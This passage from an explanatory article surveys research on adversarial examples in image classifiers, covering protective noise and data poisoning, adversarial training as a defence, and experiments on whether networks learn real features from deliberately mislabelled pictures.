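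A pretrained network already has features for the objects in the pictures, so the shortcut is no longer much easier to use than the real pattern. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) add in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* that when developers keep the early layers fixed, those layers filter out much of the protective noise.

Both papers propose stronger changes. Li and colleagues choose each class's pattern so that it pulls images of *other* classes to its label, so the pattern must overpower the object. This reduced the pretrained network's accuracy to 14.40%. The effect survived moderate image compression, but very heavy compression restored accuracy to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for clean images compressed just as much. *DiffUE* (2026) alters an image's content at a more abstract level than single pixels and claims to resist attempts to learn from protected images better than earlier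 methods do. Researchers have also extended the idea to image generators. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), protection there shows up as poor image quality or a failure to imitate a particular person or style.

These newer results come from the people who designed the methods. The owner of a photograph also has to choose the protection before uploading it and can't strengthen copies that others have already collected, while whoever collects the pictures can wait for a better way of learning from them. As of 2026, it would be unwise to rely on any of these methods to keep a face out of a recognition system permanently.

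### Adversarial training as a defence

The same changes can also be used to poison training data, and checking the labels can't reveal the attack. The best-supported defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on images altered to fool it.

Tao and colleagues proved why this should work. Let *D* be the normal data and *D̂* the poisoned data, and suppose that the attacker moved each image by at most ε. Write *R*_nat(*f*, *D*) for the average loss of a model *f* on normal data. Write *R*_adv(*f*, *D̂*) for its average loss on the poisoned data when each image is replaced by the worst one within ε. Then

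*R*_nat(*f*, *D*) ≤ *R*_adv(*f*, *D̂*).

If the attacker moved an image by at most ε, the original image still lies within ε of the poisoned one. The worst loss within ε of the poisoned image is therefore an upper limit on the loss on the original. Adversarial training lowers that limit.

Their simplified model also shows that adversarial training discards useful evidence. Suppose each picture supplies one strong measurement, which averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and 10,000 weak ones, which average +0.01 for dogs and −0.01 for cats. Every measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier uses all of them and is right 92% of the time. An attacker now shifts each weak measurement by 0.02 in the wrong direction, so that in the training data they average −0.01 for dogs and +0.01 for cats. The best classifier for these data treats the weak measurements as evidence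 for the wrong animal. On normal pictures they cancel the strong one on average, and accuracy falls to 50%. Adversarial training with changes of up to 0.02 makes the weak measurements useless, so the classifier relies on the strong one alone and is right 84% of the time.

Experiments gave similar results. Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 data poisoned in six different ways. The networks' accuracy on normal images was between 9.40% and 61.35% after ordinary training, and between 82.84% and 86.74% after adversarial training. Against the poison of Fowl and colleagues, adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.01%, while no other defence that Tao's group tried did better than 25%.

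Adversarial training lowers accuracy for developers whose data were clean all along. On clean CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.62% to 85.18%, and Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The training also takes much more computation, and Tao and colleagues warn that it can widen differences in accuracy between groups. A developer with no particular reason to suspect poisoning may well decide against it.

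The developer also has to guess how large the attacker's changes are. If the training uses smaller changes than the attacker did, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it uses much larger ones, the network loses accuracy needlessly. In practice, a somewhat low guess can still work. The best setting for most of the attacks was between half and four fifths of the attacker's limit, and a fifth was enough for the random patterns. The guarantee may not cover a visible trigger, because a few strongly altered pixels can easily exceed the limit. Tao and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which adversarial training made backdoor attacks stronger.

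In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) designed image changes to survive adversarial training. Adversarial training discards non-robust features, so they took the changes from an adversarially trained network, whose features are harder to reverse. They also found that the changes have to move every image of a class towards the same wrong class, and that choosing wrong classes at random had little effect. Similarly, wrong labels have to agree before a network learns a trigger. On CIFAR-10, the changes reduced accuracy after adversarial training from 85.14% to 56.52% on normal images, and from 51.71% to 0.57% on attacked images.

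These changes could reach 32 brightness levels per pixel, four times the limit in most of the other experiments. A developer who trained against changes of up to 8 levels would have no guarantee of resisting them, although the larger changes are easier for a person to notice. With the same 32-level limit, the older methods of Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues left accuracy on normal images at 73.42% and 78.83%, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

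## Can a network trained only on wrong labels learn the right classes?

A network can learn the right classes from wrong labels alone if each picture contains a pattern that networks use to recognise the class named by its label. People may not notice the pattern or associate it with that class. Researchers get such labels from a trained model, either by altering each picture until the model misclassifies it or by collecting the model's mistakes on unaltered pictures.

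### Useful features and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. They scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes and a label *y* of +1 or −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

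E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over normal data. Such a feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ,

where δ can be any change the attacker is allowed to make to *x*. The feature must still point to the right class on average after the attacker has done as much damage as possible. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the attacker can push its average in the second below zero.

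The simplified model by Tao and colleagues contains both kinds, with one strong measurement and 10,000 weak ones that each average only 0.01 in the right direction. The scaled sum of the weak measurements has a usefulness of 0.71, the same as the strong one. An attacker who shifts every measurement by 0.02 lowers the strong one's usefulness only to 0.69, but lowers the weak sum's to −0.71.

Ordinary training rewards robust and non-robust features equally, because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

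A feature that helps on average can still mislead a classifier on a particular picture. In the same model, the best classifier gets about 8% of unaltered pictures wrong. In a third of these cases, the strong measurement points to the right animal but the weak ones outweigh it. If people go by the strong measurement, these pictures are natural adversarial examples, even though nobody altered them. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether non-robust features can mislead real networks on unmodified photographs.

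Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their definitions. The sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as a useful, non-robust feature, even though the fragile part predicts nothing. To show that fragile patterns can predict the class by themselves, they needed training data in which only those patterns predict the class.

### Pictures altered to match a wrong label

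They built the data like this:

1. Train a network in the usual way on correctly labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture *x* with label *y*, choose a target class *t*.
3. Among all pictures *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε, search for the one that gives the network the lowest loss for the label *t*. Because ε is small, the result still looks like *x* to people.
4. Save the altered picture with the label *t*. A horse that looks normal may now have the label "cat".
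5. Train a new network, from random starting weights, on these pictures alone, and test it on normal pictures with correct labels.

They made two versions, which differ only in step 2. For the random-target dataset, they drew *t* at random from all the classes, so about one CIFAR-10 picture in ten keeps its own label. For the next-class dataset, they numbered the *C* classes from 0 to *C* − 1 and set *t* = (*y* + 1) mod *C*. Every label in this dataset is wrong, because each class gets the label of the next one and the last gets the label of the first.

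A model with two weights shows that the next-class dataset is the harder test. Suppose each picture has a visible signal, which the attacker can't change, and a hidden one, which the attacker can reverse. In normal pictures, both signals are +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. In an altered picture, the attacker sets the hidden signal to match the target class. The weights start at zero, and gradient steps continue until the model fits the labels.

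| Training data | Weight on the visible signal | Weight on the hidden signal | Score of a normal dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 (dog) |
| Altered, random target | 0 | 1 | +1 (dog) |
| Altered, always the other class | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 (undecided) |

With random targets, the visible signal matches the label only half the time, so the model learns to ignore it. When the target is always the other animal, the visible signal is always wrong, so the model can predict the label perfectly by giving that signal a negative weight. The model then learns two rules that fit the training data equally well but contradict each other on normal pictures. A normal dog would score +0.6 if the hidden signal were twice as large, but −0.6, which counts as a cat, if the visible signal were twice as large. Good accuracy after next-class training therefore means the network relied more on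 the hidden patterns than on the visible ones.

The next-class dataset also rules out robust features as the source of the network's accuracy. With random targets, the alteration may move even a robust feature slightly towards the target, and a network could learn a little from that. In the next-class dataset, a network that relied on what remains of the visible object would give the wrong answer.

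On CIFAR-10, the new network classified 63.3% of normal test pictures correctly after random-target training and 43.7% after next-class training, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. A network that relied only on the visible object would have scored close to 0% after next-class training, because it would have called every frog a horse. Ilyas and colleagues also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet pictures into a few broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The corresponding figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6%.

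The new network can be of a different type from the one used to alter the images. Ilyas and colleagues made a next-class dataset with a ResNet-50 and trained five types of network on it. The types that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally.

### Repeating the experiment with other data and other changes

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated both tests with three ways of limiting the alterations. They never used a picture's own class as its random target, so every label was wrong. Each cell gives the accuracy on normal test pictures, first for random targets and then for the next class.

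| Limit on the alteration | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the change | 92.9% / 38.4% | 54.8% / 25.1% | 77.1% / 42.8% |
| Change to any one pixel | 89.1% / 10.3% | 61.4% / 22.9% | 77.2% / 51.5% |
| Number of pixels changed | 28.4% / 0.71% | 10.5% / 1.31% | 54.9% / 16.8% |

The higher CIFAR-10 scores show that the few correct labels in the original random-target dataset were not the reason it worked. But when the attacker could change only a few pixels, the network trained on next-class MNIST digits got over 99% of normal digits wrong. It had presumably learned the digits' easily recognised shapes together with the wrong names for them. A network doesn't always learn the hidden pattern, and on simple pictures with bold shapes it often learns the shapes instead.

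Kumano and colleagues also added the alterations to images of random noise and labelled each image with its target class. This rules out accidental help from the pictures, such as a real horse in the background of a frog photograph labelled "horse". Networks trained only on this altered noise classified 28% to 33% of normal MNIST digits and 26% to 30% of Fashion-MNIST pictures correctly, compared with 10% expected by chance. On CIFAR-10 they did no better than chance, possibly because noise is too unlike photographs.

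Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reran the original CIFAR-10 experiments and got 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for the next class. The random-target result is very close to the original, while the next-class result is ten points lower. Excluding the test that changed only a few pixels, next-class scores on CIFAR-10 range from 33.4% to 51.5% across these studies, so the score evidently depends on how the researchers altered the images. Fowl and colleagues' relabelling test follows the same principle and scored even higher.

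Crawford and colleagues also repeated another of the 2019 experiments. They paired each picture with a second one, altered the first until a network's internal representation of it resembled that of the second, much as in a feature collision, and gave it the second picture's label. Most of these labels look wrong to people, but a network trained on the altered pictures and their new labels scored 81.5% on normal test pictures. That is well above 62.0%, probably because the alteration has to reproduce the network's whole representation of a real picture, not just its final output.

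### Why a faint change can outweigh the picture

The 3-versus-7 classifier shows how a new model can learn from alterations too small to see. If its weights start at zero, the first gradient step over the whole training set makes them a blend of all the training images, with the 3s added and the 7s subtracted. Let *u* be that blend, scaled to length 1. Among changes of a small length ε to an image *x*, adding ε*u* raises the score most and subtracting it lowers the score most. An altered image with target *t* (+1 or −1) is therefore *x* + *t*ε*u*.

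Now train a second classifier on *N* altered images, with the targets as labels. Its first step moves the weights in the direction

Σ *t*(*x* + *t*ε*u*) = Σ *tx* + *N*ε*u*,

because *t*² = 1. Every alteration pushes the weights along *u*, whichever label the image has. The images themselves have random signs, so they mostly cancel, and the length of their sum grows only with √*N*. If each image has length 10 and ε is 0.5, the images in a set of 10,000 add up to a length of about 1,000 and the alterations to 5,000. In a set of 100, the images would add up to about 100 and the alterations to only 50. With enough data, the second classifier ends up close to the first, although the labels bear no relation to the digits people see.

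If the target is always the other digit, the images no longer cancel. Their sum points in exactly the opposite direction to *u*, and the second classifier learns the right rule only if ε is more than half the distance between the average 3 and the average 7. A change that large would normally be easy to see. This simple model therefore explains learning from random targets but not the next-class results, which require a network that gives more weight to fragile patterns than expected from the class averages.

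Kumano and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer trained on the wrong labels agrees with a normally trained one on most new inputs, assuming the training images have almost nothing in common with one another. The proof also requires the images to be altered far less than they were in the experiments. The two networks can disagree on inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest, because the wrong labels on those few images can determine the answer.

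*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, a later paper by the same researchers (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), drops both restrictions. Its result holds for any distribution of data, but it assumes a network so wide that its weights barely change during training. The theorem guarantees that the two networks agree on an input if certain approximations of both give the same answer there and neither approximation's output is close to the boundary between classes. More pixels per image always make these conditions easier to meet, while more training images, larger alterations and longer training help only up to a point. Both papers cover only shallow networks. Kumano and colleagues say that the later theory deals with patterns in the raw pixels, whereas deep networks are thought to use more abstract ones.

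### Wrong labels on unaltered pictures

A network can learn about the right classes from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then used it to label all 50,000 training pictures and discarded those it labelled correctly. This left 18,768 pictures, each with a wrong label. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these scored 49.7% on the normal test set.

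A small example, based on one that Ilyas and colleagues gave in their reply to Wallace, shows how errors can carry this much information. A half-trained model might go mainly by background colour and label anything on green "frog", including a horse on grass, a deer in a meadow and a bird on a lawn. It also labels most frogs correctly, but Wallace's procedure discards those pictures. The pictures left under the label "frog" show different animals, none of them frogs, but all have a green background.

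A new model trained on these labels, called the student, can fit them most easily by linking green with "frog". If 80% of the frogs in new photographs are on a green background, the student will recognise 80% of them, although it has never seen a correctly labelled frog. It will also call a horse on grass a frog, because it has learned the first model's mistake along with what that model got right.

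With only two classes, the same errors would be a much less reliable guide to the right classes. If the model could answer only "frog" or "horse", every picture labelled "frog" would show a horse, and the student could fit the labels just as well by learning to call horses frogs. The next-class dataset has the same problem. With ten classes, the pictures under one label usually show several kinds of object, so the kind of object predicts the label less well than whatever the pictures have in common.

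In another of Wallace's experiments, none of the labels could be correct. He trained a network on MNIST until it recognised 99.1% of test digits, then used it to label the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. It labelled a dress "8", for example. A new network trained only on these labelled pictures classified 91.04% of MNIST digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when Wallace rescaled the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match those of MNIST. The digit network must have responded to strokes and outlines that clothes and digits share, so the new network could learn from its labels which outlines belong to which digit.

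This works less well for some kinds of pictures. Fowl and colleagues trained a network on house numbers in a similar way, and it did much worse on CIFAR-10 photographs. Pictures of clothes probably contain most of the outlines needed to tell ten digits apart, while house numbers contain little that distinguishes a deer from a dog.

In his last experiment, Wallace placed 32 points at random in a unit square, gave each a random label from two classes, and trained a small network until it got all 32 right. He then moved points by up to 0.12 in each direction so that the network changed its answer, and labelled the moved points with the new, wrong answers. A second network, trained only on the moved points, gave the original label for 23 of the original 32. Coin flips would do that well about once in a hundred tries. The second network's boundary between the classes loosely followed the first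 one's, even though the original labels were random. Wallace interprets all three of his experiments as cases of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs.

### How these labels differ from random ones

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on random CIFAR-10 labels, and it did no better than guessing on test pictures. About a tenth of those labels were correct by chance. Wallace's network had no correct labels but scored 49.7%, so the share of correct labels can't explain the difference.

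Whether a network can learn the right classes from wrong labels depends on how those labels were produced. Random labels share no pattern, but each of Wallace's labels came from a trained model, based on patterns that had predicted the class in correctly labelled data. The labels are wrong about the object but still carry information about those patterns, which a new network can learn from many pictures with the same label.

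*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) analyses a milder case, in which fewer than half of the labels in the teacher's training data are wrong. A student trained only on the teacher's predictions can correct some of these errors, because the predictions average the labels of similar examples and most of those labels are right. As the share of wrong labels approaches one half, this correction stops working unless the training amplifies the student's differences from the teacher. Wallace's error set lacks the majority of correct labels that this correction relies on, and students trained on it learn instead from what the errors have in common.

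However, wrong labels that match a trained model's answers do not always teach new networks the right classes. Crawford and colleagues rebuilt both altered datasets with an extra requirement, following a 2019 idea of Preetum Nakkiran's. Each alteration had to make one network answer with the target class while a group of other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, kept giving the original class. These datasets look the same to a person as the earlier ones, and the first network still gives the wrong labels as its answers. But new networks trained on them learned almost nothing about the right classes, scoring only 11.3% on normal pictures when the training targets were random and 7.8% when each target was the next class. The wrong labels helped new networks learn the right classes only when the alterations contained patterns that other networks also respond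 to.

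## Is what it learns a real feature of the data or a quirk of the first model?

Most of the evidence suggests that a network trained on ordinary adversarial alterations learns real features of the data, in the sense that the patterns it learns predict the class in normal pictures. But an attacker can make alterations that exploit a quirk of one trained network, and other networks learn almost nothing from these. Even the real features may be useful mainly to networks trained on labels.

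### Two possible causes of adversarial examples

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, with their replies. In the overview, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) describe two possible worlds. In the first, adversarial examples exploit flaws in a trained network, such as a large weight on a pattern that means nothing in normal pictures, and better training might remove those flaws. In the second, they exploit patterns that help to classify normal pictures, so fixing flaws would not be enough to prevent them.

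Training a new network on the mislabelled pictures can help show whether the first network learned a real feature of the data or a quirk of its own. Suppose the first network puts a large weight on a meaningless pattern. The attacker adds a little of it to get one wrong answer and subtracts a little to get another. A new network trained on the altered pictures and their wrong labels would learn the same pattern, which would not help it classify normal pictures. But in the experiment, a new network classified 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, even though every training picture was labelled as the class after its true one.

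Ilyas and colleagues also tested this network against shifted labels, counting "horse" as the right answer for a frog. It gave the shifted answer for only 16.2% of test pictures, so it relied more on the hidden patterns than on the visible objects. They then made a next-class dataset with an adversarially trained network, which makes little use of fragile patterns. A new network trained on this dataset showed the reverse, giving the right class for 5.8% of pictures and the shifted one for 65.5%, so it had learned to recognise the objects and give them the wrong labels.

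Another of their experiments removed the fragile patterns. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network represented the two similarly, then gave the altered picture the training picture's label. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way classified 48.27% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under attack (with changes of length up to 0.25). When they made the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new network had almost no resistance to attack. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the training method alone can't explain adversarial examples, because changing only the data made the same method produce a more robust network.

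That result holds only for weak attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated it, the network classified 42.2% of pictures correctly if the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3 brightness levels out of 255, but only 2.0% at 8 levels. An adversarially trained network scored 61.6% at 8 levels. They found that the new network was again using fragile patterns. Their explanation is that robust patterns are partly built out of fragile ones, so a dataset can't force a network to use only the robust combination.

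The second world also has some theoretical support. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves that, for certain two-class data, a two-layer network trained in the usual way learns features that work well on new data but fail under small changes to the input. A shortage of training examples can't be the cause of these failures in that setting.

### Faint traces of robust features

An alteration may slightly change a robust feature as well as changing a fragile one. In an example from the reply by Ilyas and colleagues, one feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the average product of label and feature is 0 before the attack and 0.1 afterwards, because the attacker has moved every picture slightly towards its new label. A new network could learn the right classes from this small correlation, although the attacker's shift is far too small to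 reverse the feature.

If the target is always the other animal, the average product starts at −1 and rises only to −0.9, so a network that learned from this feature would classify cats as dogs.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. He took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, one per class, and checked mathematically that they withstand changes of length 0.25. He then trained a second linear classifier on the altered pictures, using only these ten features. It classified 23.5% of normal test pictures correctly after random-target training and 6.81% after next-class training, compared with 10% for guessing.

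So at least part of the accuracy on the random-target dataset can come from robust features. Goh gives the share as 23.5 points out of 88, but 88% matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. His test used CIFAR-10, on which the original network scored 63.3%, so the share is larger than he suggests. It could be larger still, because a deep network could pick up robust features that a linear one misses. Ilyas and colleagues' own results also suggest that robust features can contribute, since a random-target dataset made with an adversarially trained network gave 25.2% accuracy.

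Goh found no leakage in the next-class dataset and considers it plausible that fragile features account for most of the accuracy there. That accuracy, 43.7%, is therefore better evidence for real, fragile features than the higher figure of 63.3%.

In a second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh asked what such features might look like. He considered features that are weighted sums of pixels. If the weights have length 1 and the sum has a standard deviation of σ across normal pictures, scaling it to a variance of 1 means dividing by σ. A change of length ε can then shift the feature by ε/σ, so

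usefulness under attack = ρ − ε/σ,

where ρ is the feature's usefulness on normal data. Take two features with a usefulness of 0.5 and an attacker with ε = 0.25. If σ is 5, the usefulness under attack is 0.45. If σ is 0.1, it is −2. A fragile feature, in other words, is one that varies little from one normal picture to the next.

Goh looked for useful, fragile features that separate CIFAR-10's trucks from its frogs, but found none among the basic patterns of variation in the pictures. The patterns of fine detail were fragile, but each was also less useful. He could make a feature that was both useful and fragile by adding up many weak patterns, as in Tao and colleagues' model with 10,000 weak measurements, or by mixing a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such mixtures. But mixtures can't explain the next-class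 result, because the attacker would reverse only the useless part, leaving the robust part attached to the wrong label.

### Copying the first network

Wallace explains the same experiments as distillation, since the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them. His best evidence is that the alterations aren't necessary. His network trained on unaltered pictures scored higher than Ilyas and colleagues' network did after next-class training.

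Ilyas and colleagues replied that their new networks often had a different architecture from the first one, so these networks could not have copied its weights. They could only have learned to use the same features, as Ilyas and colleagues had claimed. If the first network's features had been useless on normal pictures, a network that copied them would have done badly on those pictures too.

This reply leaves little disagreement about the CIFAR-10 results. Distillation describes how a pattern passes from one network to another, and the features explain why the second network is right about new pictures. The reply is convincing on that point, but a network can also copy a quirk. Wallace's experiment used 32 randomly labelled points with no real classes to learn, and the second network still recovered much of the first one's boundary. To count as real, a pattern must therefore work on new pictures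 that people have labelled, as well as being shared by the two networks.

A broader version of Wallace's explanation would be that anyone can reconstruct a network from enough of its answers, whatever the inputs are. This is true of a linear classifier, which requires only slightly more answers than it has weights. Ilyas and colleagues point out that deep networks have far more capacity than linear classifiers, and that earlier researchers failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its answers to random noise. They considered another *Distill* comment, by Preetum Nakkiran, even stronger evidence.

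### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for alterations that fool one network and no other. He trained ten more networks of the same type from different starting weights and altered each picture *x* to minimise

*L*(*f*, *x*, *t*) + average of *L*(*f*ᵢ, *x*, *y*) over the ten networks,

where *f* is the network under attack, *f*ᵢ is one of the ten, *L* is the loss, *t* is the target class and *y* is the original class. If the attack tried to turn a dog into a plane by making the picture bluer, the ten networks would respond to the blue as well, so the second term discourages that kind of change.

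When Nakkiran limited the change to each pixel, the altered pictures fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. A newly trained network, not one of the ten, assigned them the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for pictures from an ordinary attack. When he limited the total size of the change instead, the rates for the new network were 1.7% and 82.5%.

Nakkiran then trained new networks on next-class datasets made in both ways. The right-hand column shows the share of test pictures that the network assigned to the next class, following the pattern in its training labels.

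| How the next-class dataset was made | Right class | Next class |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, adversarially trained network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, limit on total size | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, limit per pixel | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring, limit on total size | 2.8% | 70.8% |
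| Nakkiran, non-transferring, limit per pixel | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on the non-transferring examples learned to give the visible objects their wrong labels, and learned almost nothing about the right classes. Crawford and colleagues later got a similar result.

This limits what the features can explain, because some adversarial examples evidently contain no pattern that helps classify normal pictures. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They argue that removing every quirk would still leave the adversarial examples that come from real features.

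Nakkiran's result is stronger evidence against the idea that a network can be copied from its answers alone. The labels matched the first network's answers for about 99% of his altered pictures, yet the new networks didn't learn to classify normal pictures the way the first network did.

The fourth row of the table is also awkward for Ilyas and colleagues. In their reply, they argue that if ordinary attacks added only a small trace of real features, new networks would mostly learn the visible objects. That didn't happen with their own dataset, but in Nakkiran's run with a limit per pixel, the network named the next class far more often than the right one, as it would if it had mostly learned the visible objects. It still named the right class more often than chance, so it had learned something real, but the hidden patterns don't always outweigh the visible objects.

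Nakkiran also made a dataset in which adversarial examples can't come from fragile features. Every image is almost completely black or almost completely white, with slight random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a rule based on overall brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changes of just 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer for almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the damage came from fitting the noisy labels, as in the experiments by Sanyal and colleagues.

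### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) offer an explanation that doesn't need fragile features. Natural pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible images, and Shamir and colleagues treat this part as a thin sheet, or manifold. They argue that training first pulls the boundary between the classes close to the whole sheet, then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training picture ends up on the correct side. This is easier for a network than building a steep wall between the classes, but it leaves the boundary so close to every picture that a short step off the sheet is enough to change the answer. The step looks like noise because it leads away from natural pictures of either class.

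They apply this to a version of the next-class experiment with two classes, cats and guacamole. Suppose the sheet is flat, with every normal picture at height 0, and the network answers "cat" above its boundary and "guacamole" below it. After normal training, the boundary runs at height −1 under the cats and +1 over the guacamoles, where 1 stands for a very small distance. The attacker changes the network's answers by lowering each cat to −2 and raising each guacamole to +2.

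A second network trains on these altered pictures with the new labels. Its boundary first moves close to them and then bends to put them on the correct sides. It has to pass above the lowered cats, which are labeled "guacamole", at about −1, and below the raised guacamoles, which are labeled "cat", at about +1. The second boundary ends up almost where the first one was. A normal cat at height 0 lies above this boundary, so the network classifies it as "cat".

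In this example, all normal pictures have the same height, so height can't predict their class, yet the second network still classifies them correctly. Ilyas and colleagues' main inference from the second network's accuracy is that the attacker's pattern exists in normal pictures. If real networks work like this example, the accuracy doesn't prove that. Shamir and colleagues are more cautious and write that their explanation does not necessarily contradict the one based on features. Goh's formula suggests how the two could fit together. Normal pictures vary very little in directions off the sheet, but that small variation may still differ between cats and guacamoles.

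Shamir and colleagues support their model with experiments on natural images and with small networks trained on a line in two dimensions and a flat sheet in three, where they could watch the boundary move close to the data and then form dimples. But several other results are hard to explain with geometry alone. Wallace's network learned from unaltered pictures, which hadn't been moved off the sheet. Kumano and colleagues trained networks on altered random noise, which isn't near the sheet at all, and these networks recognised some normal digits. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples crossed the first network's boundary just as ordinary ones do, yet new networks learned almost nothing from them. Shamir and colleagues allow for boundaries that differ between networks away from the data, but this doesn't explain which crossings other networks will share. Their account of the mislabelled data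 also covers only two classes.

### What the theorems by Kumano and colleagues settle

In both proofs by Kumano and colleagues, the attacker's change is essentially a weighted sum of the training pictures, much like the blend of 3s and 7s in the digit classifier. This supports Ilyas and colleagues' view that the changes contain information about the classes, even when they look like noise.

The assumptions exclude most of what happens in practice. Kumano and colleagues first assumed that the training pictures are mutually orthogonal, which means that multiplying any two pixel by pixel and adding up the results gives about zero. Pictures of the same class then have no more in common than pictures of different classes, although a classifier normally learns shared patterns. A dataset like CIFAR-10 also couldn't satisfy the condition exactly. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so at most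 3,072 pictures can be exactly orthogonal to one another, and the training set has 50,000.

The very wide networks in the later theorem by Kumano and colleagues can't gradually learn new internal features, though learning such features is probably much of why deep networks work well.

The later theorem assumes nothing about the data, so it should also apply when the original labels are arbitrary and there is nothing real to learn. It guarantees only that a network trained on the wrong labels mostly agrees with a normally trained one, not that either is right. It therefore explains how both real features and quirks could pass from one wide network to another, but it can't show which of them a particular alteration contains.

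### How often attacks use quirks

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this in 2026. They call an adversarial example a bug if it doesn't work by adding or removing patterns typical of the data. To detect bugs, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and averaged their outputs. They measured how much this average changed between the original picture and the altered one, then divided by the typical difference between normal pictures of the two classes involved. A result near 1 means that the alteration changes the other networks' average output about as much as switching to a normal picture of the other class would. A result near 0 means that the average barely changes, so the attack has exploited a quirk of one network.

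The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a result below 0.1. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights where small changes hardly raise the loss.

| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not given |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not given |
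| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | not given | not given | 24.5% |
| 32 | not given | not given | 3.5% |

Very small changes often exploit quirks, while larger ones mostly use patterns that other networks recognise. This helps reconcile the 2019 results. With changes of up to 8 levels, an ordinary attack on an ordinary network almost always finds shared patterns, so Ilyas and colleagues could use such attacks to train new networks. Changes of that size can still exploit quirks, but Nakkiran had to search for them deliberately.

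Crawford and colleagues also checked whether the altered pictures kept their effect after the random changes used in training, which were flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. The network still assigned ordinary adversarial examples with changes of up to 16 levels to the target class 95.1% of the time. It assigned non-transferring ones to the target class only 3.9% of the time, and returned them to their original class 85.7% of the time. A quirk seems to be a dip in the network's loss so small and sharp that almost any further change moves the picture out of it.

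Sharpness-aware minimisation made bugs rarer but didn't make the features more robust. With or without sharpness-aware minimisation, fooling a network by changing the shared patterns took about 3.3 brightness levels per pixel on average, compared with about 13 after adversarial training. Removing bugs and making features robust are therefore separate problems, as Engstrom and colleagues had argued.

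The measure has limits. Crawford and colleagues say that bugs and features probably lie on a continuous scale, and that the measure may fail when repeated training runs give very different networks. The four extra networks also had the same design, data and training method as the one under attack, so if all such networks share a quirk, the measure counts it as a feature of the data.

### Patterns that only some training methods use

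*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether fragile patterns also help networks that learn from pictures without labels, using three training methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same picture. Masked-image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise. Li and colleagues trained networks on pictures containing mainly robust or mainly fragile features, which they made by matching representations, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and compared its accuracy with that of the same method trained on normal pictures.

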